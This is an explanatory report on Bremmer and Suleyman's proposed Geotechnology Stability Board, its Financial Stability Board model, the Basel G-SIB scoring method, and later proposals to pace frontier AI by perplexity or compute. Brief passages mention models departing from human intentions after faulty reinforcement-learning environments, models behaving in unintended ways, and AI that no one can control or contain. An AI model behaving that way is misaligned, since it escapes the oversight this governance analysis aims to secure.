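# The Geotechnology Stability Board: Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal and its Financial Stability Board model

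## What did Bremmer and Suleyman propose, and why?

The Geotechnology Stability Board is a proposed international body that would preserve geopolitical stability amid rapid AI-driven change. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) named the board and described it in three paragraphs of *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay the magazine Foreign Affairs published that August. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that assesses risks to the world financial system and coordinates policy on them. The G20, a group of large economies, created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis.

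Bremmer is a political-risk analyst who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group and the news outlet GZERO Media. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 ran Inflection AI, a developer of language models, so he led a company in the industry that the board would oversee. The essay discloses his role when it mentions Inflection among seven developers that made voluntary safety pledges in July 2023.

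### Why rules made by states alone would fail

Bremmer and Suleyman's argument starts from how easily AI spreads. Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with building one. Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked online within days of its debut in March 2023. By that summer, open-source teams had matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with models less than one-sixtieth its size. Bremmer and Suleyman expected later models to spread in the same way, two or three years after the leading labs had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. (They call such models "open-source", but the more exact term is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download, copy and run the model's trained parameters.) If a dangerous model can cross any border, strict rules in some countries achieve little while other countries have none.

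Outside China, meanwhile, a handful of private companies decide what AI models can do and who gets access to them, and only these companies understand most of what they are building. Bremmer and Suleyman call the result a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold power that once belonged to states. Later spending figures are consistent with this view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. But these figures show only who builds AI, not who is able to regulate it. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves list European laws that regulate digital platforms, but they object that those laws took a decade or more and that AI moves too fast for that.

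States also race each other. Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a contest with one winner, and each fears the other's lead more than the technology itself. Both see a pause to assess the risks as unilateral disarmament. So rules that governments negotiate among themselves will come late, leave out the companies that matter most, and require rivals to give up an advantage.

The appeal to governments' limited understanding of AI is the weakest part of the argument for having companies sign an international agreement. Governments that do not understand AI can demand information, and Bremmer and Suleyman want audits that give regulators direct access to important models. Neither measure requires a company to sign an international agreement. The case for making companies signatories has to rest instead on their control of the technology, and on the idea that they can obstruct or outrun rules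 they had no part in making.

### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman took the name for their alternative from finance. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads and damages a whole system. A bank's collapse, for example, can impose losses on its creditors, frighten depositors into emptying other banks, and leave healthy businesses unable to borrow. Macroprudential policy is regulation that aims at the stability of the whole financial system rather than the soundness of single firms. These two aims can conflict. A bank that sells risky assets in a falling market makes itself safer, but if every bank sells at once, prices collapse and all of them end up worse off.

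Technoprudentialism is Bremmer and Suleyman's word for the same aim applied to AI: reducing risks to global stability without choking off innovation. Eurasia Group published two one-page notes on the scheme in the same month, and its *Technoprudentialism* (2023) makes a stronger claim than the essay does. It argues that macroprudential governance operates largely above ordinary politics because everyone recognises how important financial stability is as a public good, and that technoprudential governance would likewise sit "above" geopolitics. This is hard to reconcile with the essay because it depends on a consensus that Bremmer and Suleyman say is missing. They describe a zero-sum race between the two leading powers and concede that few powerful groups want AI contained.

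Five principles are meant to guide the whole framework:

- Precautionary: some harms may be irreversible, so governance should prevent them rather than repair them, and developers carry the burden of showing that a system is reasonably safe.
- Agile: the rules must be able to change course as the technology does.
- Inclusive: technology companies attend international summits and sign agreements, and scientists, trade unions and civil society groups get seats too. States keep a final veto over policy, and governments must guard against regulatory capture, the bending of a regulator's decisions to suit the firms it regulates.
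- Impermeable: the rules cover every country and every stage of the supply chain, from chip production to end use. Joining should be easy and leaving costly.
- Targeted: different risks call for different tools, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement.

Impermeability is the most demanding of these, and it is hard to reconcile with Bremmer and Suleyman's account of AI. They grant that governments can do little to stop a model from spreading once someone has trained it. They also hold that a single loophole or defector is enough to let dangerous AI spread, which would mean that a regime covering nearly everyone still fails. If they are exaggerating, a partial regime could be worth having, and their case for universal coverage is much weaker.

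### The board among three regimes

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed at least three institutions. A global scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would advise governments on what AI is and what risks it carries. A second institution would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, applying the monitoring and verification methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres.

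The proposed board is the third. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that it is needed because a deal between two superpowers would not cover everyone who can do damage. Criminals, state-sponsored hackers and lone attackers can use models that circulate freely, so some institution has to respond when a dangerous disruption occurs.

All three regimes borrow from existing ones, which is a little awkward because Bremmer and Suleyman criticise others for forcing AI into old frameworks and call for "starting from scratch". They answer that each institution must be new in design and can take only inspiration from its predecessor. They therefore offer the FSB as a starting point for the board, not a blueprint.

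### What the text gives the board

Readers usually credit the board with five functions. The text supports them unevenly.

Bremmer and Suleyman propose two of these functions, assessing vulnerabilities and coordinating regulators, mostly by analogy. They write that the FSB does both and then call for a "similarly technocratic body" for AI. About the board itself, they write only that national regulators and international standard-setting bodies would support it, and that it would pool expertise and resources. They do not explain what it would measure or whether regulators would have to act on its advice. Eurasia Group's other note, *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), explicitly assigns both functions to the board.

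Bremmer and Suleyman explicitly include direct engagement with technology companies in both places. They reason that large technology firms matter to geopolitical stability much as systemically important banks matter to financial stability, so the board should have a single, direct line to them. They expected this to hinder regulatory arbitrage (moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the laxest rules) and to stop firms from hiding behind the country where they are registered. The essay doesn't specify the form of engagement, which could be anything from a regular meeting to formal supervision.

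The board would also pre-empt or respond to AI-related crises and reduce the risk of contagion. The essay doesn't define a crisis, and the board's fifth function is the only clear instrument it names for dealing with one. If someone uploads an extremely dangerous model, the board "must have the clear authority—and ability" to take it down, or to direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this means some online censorship. They see it as filling a gap, since no one was responsible for governing open-weight models.

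An institution can assess, coordinate and talk to companies by persuasion, but taking down a model requires the authority to command, and the FSB, which rests on no treaty, has no such authority. This power also conflicts with the inclusive principle. If states keep a final veto, the board cannot direct a national authority whose government refuses. Letting states veto the general rules but binding them to individual decisions could reconcile the two, but Bremmer and Suleyman do not draw that distinction.

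Neither of Eurasia Group's notes includes the takedown power. In the note on the three regimes, the board only works with global and national authorities and reacts when disruptions occur. A one-page summary has to leave things out, so the omission may mean nothing. Still, someone who read only the note would picture a coordinating body fairly close to the FSB, rather than the board in the essay, which can give orders. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* compares the board's management of AI's disruptive forces to financial authorities' management of monetary policy. Monetary policy is mainly the setting of interest rates, which a central bank does on its own authority. That differs from coordinating regulators in many countries, so even Bremmer's own outlet used the financial analogy loosely.

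Nowhere in the essay or the notes is there a design for the institution. The main gaps are these:

- Membership. The authors want all major AI players to support each regime, but they do not name the states that would sit on the board or say whether companies would have seats.
- Voting. States have a veto over policy in general. Whether one state could block a decision for everyone is open.
- Funding. The board would pool resources, and no one is named as the payer.
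- Legal basis. "Authority rooted in government support" could describe a treaty, a set of national laws or a political promise.
- Triggers. There is no test for an "extremely dangerous" model, no indication of who would apply one, and no time limit for acting.

Anyone who describes how the board would work has to fill these gaps with their own answers, not Bremmer and Suleyman's.

### Before and after the essay

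The idea of copying the FSB for digital technology predates Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal. In 2019, Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Digital Stability Board. In a policy brief for the G20, *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, Fay and Medhora (2021) set out how it might work. Bremmer and Suleyman do not mention it.

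Fay and Medhora based their argument on the history of banking. In the 1990s and 2000s, banks and insurers grew very large under light regulation because people assumed that self-interest and reputation would restrain them. The Financial Stability Forum, the international body that then monitored financial stability, was a "talk shop" whose recommendations no country had to follow. The G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board only during the financial crisis. Fay and Medhora thought the big social media platforms were in the same position as the banks before the crisis, and wanted the G20 to act again.

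Bremmer and Suleyman's board would have a plenary that met about once a year and reported to the G20, with working groups of regulators, standard-setters, civil society and the platforms. It would coordinate standards for data, AI and platforms, monitor whether countries applied them, and assess new vulnerabilities. Assessing vulnerabilities would require access to the platforms' data and algorithms, which Bremmer and Suleyman expected the platforms to resist. In peer review, member countries usually check one another's performance and the results are published. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to extend this to the companies as well. The board would start modestly, with a working group on digital standards.

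Fay and Medhora's design is fuller than anything in Bremmer and Suleyman's 2023 essay, but more modest. Fay and Medhora gave their board no power to remove anything from the internet. They also allowed for national variation to reflect different values and cultures, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a regime without gaps.

Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected in a published letter that the essay ignored existing policy work. He is partly right. Bremmer and Suleyman discuss the EU's AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima process and the British government's voluntary approach. But they don't mention the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 both adopted in 2019, or UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

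Bremmer and Suleyman's follow-up work in 2023 focused more on other parts of their plan than on the board. Their October proposal for an international panel on AI safety fits the first of the three regimes, the scientific one. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), published that December in F&D, the International Monetary Fund's magazine, restates the five principles but does not mention the board, though the magazine's readers would have understood the comparison with the FSB better than most.

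The UN AI Advisory Body later used the same vocabulary. The United Nations convened this group of 39 experts for twelve months from October 2023, and Bremmer was its co-rapporteur. The body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), suggests that a "techno-prudential model", akin to the macroprudential framework in central banking, might help protect global stability from AI risks. Unlike the essay, it says that any such model must be grounded in human rights principles. Its table of possible functions includes an emergency response capacity with "off-switches", and allows 36 months to set it up, compared with 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment. The interim report does not propose an institution to do any of this.

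The idea had faded by the following September. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, does not use the term "techno-prudential" in its seven recommendations or its closing reflections on institutional models. The advisory body concluded that no one had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Respondents to its consultation had also pointed out that such powers would need treaty obligations first. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue at which states could voluntarily share serious AI incidents, and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

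The final report still cites the FSB as an example of a body that manages financial risk without a treaty. It leaves open the possibility of a new institution to monitor severe and systemic AI risks if those risks become clearer. One possible threshold is the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain. It is unclear how far this reflects Bremmer's own view, because the report records a majority consensus and its members did not have to endorse every point. It is also not established whether he or Suleyman has argued for the Geotechnology Stability Board in 2025 or 2026.

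## How do the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee work?

The FSB does not supervise banks and writes few detailed rules itself. Most of the rules people associate with it come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international minimum standards for banks, especially for capital. A bank's capital is mainly the money it has raised from shareholders or kept from its profits. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

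### Origins

West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the German business day on June 26, 1974. The Cologne bank had lost heavily on currency trades. Foreign banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks but were still waiting for their dollars in New York, so one national supervisor's decision caused losses abroad. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee. It meets in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

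After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999 to bring finance ministries, central banks and supervisors together. G20 leaders replaced it with the FSB at their London summit in April 2009, adding large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. They agreed to strengthen the FSB at Cannes in November 2011, and in January 2013 it became an association under Swiss law. This allowed it to sign contracts and hire staff in its own name but gave it no authority over its members.

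### Who sits on them

The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and standard-setting bodies (FSB, 2026). The Basel Committee is one of these bodies. Six regional groups connect the FSB to about 70 other jurisdictions.

The plenary of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) includes all members and decides by consensus. Economies have one to three seats, depending on their size. A steering committee guides the work between meetings, and standing committees handle vulnerabilities, regulatory cooperation, the implementation of standards, and the budget. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. Secretary General John Schindler runs its secretariat, which has a few dozen staff. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the secretariat in Basel and provides most of its funding.

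The Basel Committee's 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Like the FSB, it decides by consensus. Finance ministries sit on the FSB but not on the Basel Committee. Their membership in the FSB matters because rescuing a bank can require public money, which supervisors cannot commit.

The plenary spends much of its time comparing risks. In June 2026 its members discussed high asset prices, heavy government debt, the cyber risks of new AI models, and the rapid growth of private credit, which has not been through a long recession. These discussions don't oblige anyone to act, and several other institutions have to take up a concern before it changes what banks do.

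### One reform from start to finish

The rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) illustrate the whole process. These banks must meet stricter requirements because the failure of any one of them would threaten the world financial system.

The vulnerability became obvious in 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed and markets seized up. Governments responded by rescuing other large institutions. The rescues created a new problem, because creditors who expect a rescue will lend to big banks cheaply and with little regard for their risks. In 2009 G20 leaders asked the FSB for a remedy, and in 2010 they endorsed its framework. The Basel Committee then worked out how to measure a bank's systemic importance. In November 2011 the FSB published a first list of systemically important banks and a set of measures to apply to them.

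According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), national authorities apply four kinds of requirement to a listed bank. It must hold extra capital and have enough debt that authorities can write off or convert into shares if it fails. It must plan for its own orderly failure, and regulators from its main countries review the plan together. Supervisors also expect more of its risk management and data.

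None of this binds a bank until national authorities put it into law. The Federal Reserve, for instance, wrote the Basel Committee's threshold into an American regulation (copied on CustomsMobile) under which a bank holding company is a G-SIB if it scores 130 basis points or more. Countries phased in the extra capital between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 the Basel Committee published peer reviews of the five jurisdictions where G-SIBs were then based (China, the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United States) and graded them all "compliant".

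### How a bank gets its score

The Basel Committee measures how much damage a bank's failure could do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Its score uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20%.

| Category | Indicators and weights |
| --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities issued (6.67% each) |
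| Substitutability | Payments and assets held in custody (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities (10% each) |

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000, which gives the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The bank's final score is the average of its five category scores.

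The one exception is the substitutability category, which the Basel Committee capped at 500 points. The committee had found in 2013 that the category was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended.

Take an invented bank with €3 trillion of exposures in a sample that totals €100 trillion. It scores 300 for size. Suppose it also scores 280 for interconnectedness, 900 for substitutability, 320 for complexity and 240 for cross-border activity. The cap cuts the 900 to 500, so:

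(300 + 280 + 500 + 320 + 240) ÷ 5 = 328

That puts the bank at the top of bucket 2, which runs from 230 to 329. It must therefore hold extra capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. (Risk-weighting counts risky loans at full value or more, and safe ones at less than full value.) If those assets come to €600 billion, the bank needs an extra €9 billion. Without the cap, it would score 408 and need an extra €12 billion.

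The Basel Committee has kept the thresholds fixed since 2012. The FSB published the latest list, which has 29 banks, on 25 November 2026. Qi (2026) listed many of them by bucket in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布，5家国有大行组别不变*.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
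| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, among them Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, MUFG and Wells Fargo |

Bucket 5 is left empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further. Only two banks changed bucket in 2026 (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026). BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2, so from January 2028 it must hold another €500 million in capital for every €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The Japanese bank MUFG moved down to bucket 1, and its requirement falls immediately unless the Japanese authorities delay the change.

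Supervisors can use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score implies, as the Basel Committee acknowledges. Banks also have an incentive to manage their figures to stay below the thresholds. Two more points would put the invented bank in bucket 3 and require it to hold another €3 billion of capital, so it has good reason to shrink its balance sheet just before the reporting date, a practice regulators call window dressing. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to counter window dressing and opened a consultation on the whole scoring method.

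### Did the reforms work?

In 2021 the FSB published an evaluation of its "too big to fail" reforms, covering the extra capital, the closer supervision and the plans for orderly failure. A working group of its members compared systemically important banks with other banks before and after the reforms. The group used market prices to estimate how much less big banks paid to borrow because investors expected a rescue, and built an index of how far each member jurisdiction had adopted the legal powers to wind down a bank.

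The group found that the capital ratios of systemically important banks had roughly doubled since 2011. The borrowing advantage had shrunk from its crisis peak but not disappeared. The group saw no significant loss of credit to the wider economy and judged that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. It also found that governments were still supporting failing banks and that obstacles to winding down a large one remained.

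The capital figures are reliable because they come from the banks' accounts. The conclusions about orderly failure are much less certain because the FSB was assessing its own reforms, though with advice from outside academics, and because no G-SIB had yet failed under the new rules. One came close enough to failure two years later to test those rules.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse was in bucket 1. At the end of 2022 it reported high-quality capital equal to 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. But after years of scandals and losses its customers no longer trusted it, and its deposits fell by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of that year. Capital absorbs losses, but it does not provide the cash to repay depositors who all leave at once.

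Swiss authorities took the decisions that followed:

- On 15 March 2023 the Swiss National Bank promised emergency cash. Credit Suisse announced overnight that it would borrow up to 50 billion francs.
- On 19 March the government used emergency powers to let the central bank lend up to 200 billion francs more, half of it under a federal guarantee. Credit Suisse's borrowing reached 168 billion francs in total.
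- UBS agreed the same day to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs, without a shareholder vote. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first 5 billion.
- FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of its bonds.

UBS gave up the guarantees that August, and taxpayers lost nothing. But the Swiss authorities had prepared a plan, as the FSB's standards required, to keep the bank running by imposing losses on a wider group of creditors. They set that plan aside and chose a merger with public backing instead.

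The FSB made none of these decisions. It had no money to lend and no power over any of the parties. It helped indirectly, because Swiss, American and British regulators had spent years planning together for this bank's failure under FSB standards, so they already knew one another and the bank's structure.

The FSB was more active afterwards. In October 2023 it published a review of that spring's bank failures, concluding that the Swiss could have carried out the prepared plan. It also identified weaknesses, such as the legal difficulty of imposing losses on bonds that investors hold in other countries, especially the United States. In February 2024 it published a peer review of Switzerland, recommending stronger powers for FINMA and a permanent public source of emergency funding. In October 2026, three and a half years after the rescue, it published a peer review of public backstop funding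 across its membership.

### Soft law and its limits

Both bodies work through soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not legally binding in a country until it writes them into its own law. The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Under its own charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Its members commit only to applying the standards at home by an agreed date and to letting other members check the result.

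Peer review is the main source of pressure to comply. The Basel Committee compares a country's rules with the standard and publishes one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports a typical grade, for a rule requiring banks to fund long-term lending with stable money. A poor grade can embarrass a government and worry investors, but it carries no penalty. In 2014 the committee found the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and European banks kept operating under them.

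The last part of Basel III, the set of bank standards that followed the financial crisis, has been a harder test of this system than the G-SIB rules were. It limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital requirements. The committee completed it in December 2017 and asked members to apply it from January 2023, a date it had pushed back because of the pandemic.

American regulators published their version in July 2023. It went beyond the international minimum, and they estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the proposal differed significantly from the Basel text and failed because Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it.

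The agencies tried again in March 2026 with a proposal that would raise the main asset threshold for the stricter rules from $100 billion to $700 billion (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). They expect the proposal, together with changes to their stress tests, to reduce capital requirements modestly (Debevoise, 2026). The narrower scope does not necessarily breach the Basel standard, which covers only internationally active banks.

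Comments closed on 18 June 2026, and the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). So the United States will apply the standard about four years late at best. It is unclear whether regulators had adopted the main rule by early December 2026.

When one country delays a standard that every government has accepted, fear of regulatory arbitrage can lead others to delay it too. The European Union has twice postponed its version of the rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face tougher requirements than their American rivals.

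But soft law does not always lower standards. The United States calculates the G-SIB surcharge by both the Basel method and its own, and applies the higher result. Six American banks therefore face larger surcharges than the Basel Committee asks for, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). A proposed Federal Reserve reform could narrow it. Whether standards were lowered or raised, American politics has decided how much capital American banks hold, within the Basel Committee's framework.

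### Accountability and speed

In her chapter on these bodies, the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner criticises them for weak accountability, opacity and the risk of regulatory capture. The chapter appears in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of lessons for AI governance from older international institutions.

The accountability problem is worse while a standard is being drafted than when countries decide whether to adopt it. Officials negotiate the standard in Basel, and legislators at home first see it as a finished international commitment. They can still stop it, as the opposition in Congress to the 2023 proposal showed, but they have far less chance to shape it.

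The FSB and the Basel Committee are only partly transparent. The FSB's plenary meets in private and publishes a short summary that does not reveal who disagreed with whom. The G-SIB scores are fairly open. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals, each bank's indicators and the cut-off scores, so an outsider can redo the calculation. However, outsiders can't reconstruct the bargaining that produced the weights.

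It is harder to judge whether the banking industry has captured these bodies. Only public bodies have seats, and the first wave of reforms after 2008 imposed large costs on banks. But far more banks than representatives of depositors or taxpayers respond to consultations, and banks supply the data behind their own scores, though national authorities validate it. The collapse of the 2023 American proposal shows that the industry can also get its way when countries turn Basel's agreements into national rules.

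The case for informality is that governments would not have agreed to anything stronger, or not in time. Microsoft makes a similar argument in its foreword to the collection, where it says binding treaties were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War than they are today. Microsoft is a large AI developer, so it has an interest in how strict any AI regime would be. The FSB published its first G-SIB list 31 months after the London summit. The Basel Committee has since capped one category in the method behind the list, revised the method in 2018 and reopened it in 2026, without any parliament having to ratify an amendment.

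Implementing agreements has been slower than reaching them. Putting the last Basel III standards into national law has taken much longer than negotiating the G-SIB rules did, and by 2026 the FSB was reviewing how to get its recommendations implemented. The system worked fastest in the years right after 2008, when governments had just paid for a crisis and their regulators already had legal powers over the banks.

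## Could a board monitor AI risk and coordinate regulators as finance does?

Of the proposed board's functions, assessing vulnerabilities and coordinating regulators are the closest to the FSB's daily work. To do the same for AI, the board would need a risk that officials can measure and national regulators with the power to act on the findings, both of which finance had before the FSB existed.

### Is AI risk systemic?

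The FSB already treats AI as a systemic risk, but only to finance. In October 2025 it reported on how authorities could track financial firms' use of AI, and found that most authorities were at an early stage and had too little comparable data. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. On 28 August Bailey, its chair, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

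Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattack. He wrote that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks, and that this could undermine confidence across the whole system because financial firms rely on the same few outside suppliers (Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). Roland (2026) quotes the line "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. Bailey added that a country with weak laws or slow recovery could make others more vulnerable.

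Shared dependence matters even when every firm looks safe on its own. Suppose ten banks screen payments with AI, and each bank's model fails on 1% of days. All ten fail together on about one day in ten billion if they use five unrelated models, two banks to each, but on one day in a hundred if they all use the same model. A supervisor who inspects the banks separately would find the same 1% failure rate in both cases. This is the macroprudential argument, and it applies fairly well to AI.

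Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and chair of the FSB from 2011 to 2018, made a similar point in June 2026. Anthropic had just taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an American order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, and Yeni Şafak's *Carney warns US AI export ban exposes Big Tech reliance risks* (2026) report that Carney drew a parallel with the 2008 crisis. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, quote narrower remarks, in which he says that countries rely too heavily on certain models and should diversify.

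The episode supports the case for watching concentration, but it differs from the 2008 financial crisis. A government shut off a supplier; no model malfunctioned, and no loss spread from one company to the next. A board of governments would therefore have to be willing to list a member's export policy among the vulnerabilities it found.

The comparison also weakens because AI harm can start and spread differently. Supervisors can estimate how far a bank's losses would spread because banks report what they owe one another. AI developers have no comparable network of debts through which one model's failure would bring down another. One person misusing a model, or a single model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, could cause serious harm without a chain of institutions. A company's size is a poor guide to the risk, since a small company's open-weight model could do more damage than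 a large company's well-guarded one. Public money can also repair much of the damage from a bank failure, but not from an engineered epidemic.

So the FSB's methods would help a board map who depends on which model, but wouldn't help it much in judging how dangerous a particular model is. Bailey's letter contains the same divide. According to the FSB's summary, it also covers the borrowing and optimism behind high prices for AI-related investments, a familiar financial risk that regulators can follow through market data. But the FSB is still looking at what it can do about frontier AI itself within its mandate and expertise.

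### What could serve as AI's capital ratio?

AI has no single measure equivalent to a bank's capital ratio, which is calculated from audited accounts in roughly the same way across banks. Supervisors can use that ratio to compare banks and can attach requirements to it.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than this. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold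 of 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

This is a problem for any agreement that relies on counting chips, including the arms-control regime that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed alongside the board. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out that unmonitored computing clusters may soon be powerful enough for dangerous models. A reply in the same thread notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so its strongest ones may still have used more.

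OpenAI has proposed a different measure. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p each time, over N tokens, then:

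loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, where lower is better. Its average uncertainty is the same as that of a choice among four equally likely options.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,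 they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

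- Loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Developers can make the figure worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
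- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first drawback is serious but not fatal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved on a broad capability index about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect.

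Bank supervisors are familiar with gaming, and they have responded with audits and closer reporting rather than abandoning ratios. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a crude example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors who could read the training code and data would catch tricks like this, but that subtler cases might be hard to judge. They also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms while a limit holds, so capabilities could jump if someone relaxed or broke it. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party does the judging.

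The proposed board could be that third party, though neither OpenAI nor Bremmer and Suleyman suggest it. It would need to make clear that perplexity indicates how powerful a model is, and so corresponds more to a bank's size than to its capital, which protects it against losses. The closest thing to capital is the safeguards that Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate, and no one has a standard measure of those. A board could still use a capability measure to decide which models need stricter treatment, much as the Basel Committee uses its score to sort banks into buckets, but it would have more trouble deciding how much stricter that treatment should be. In an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argued that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A gap of 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3 is therefore little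 help in deciding how much extra protection o3 would need.

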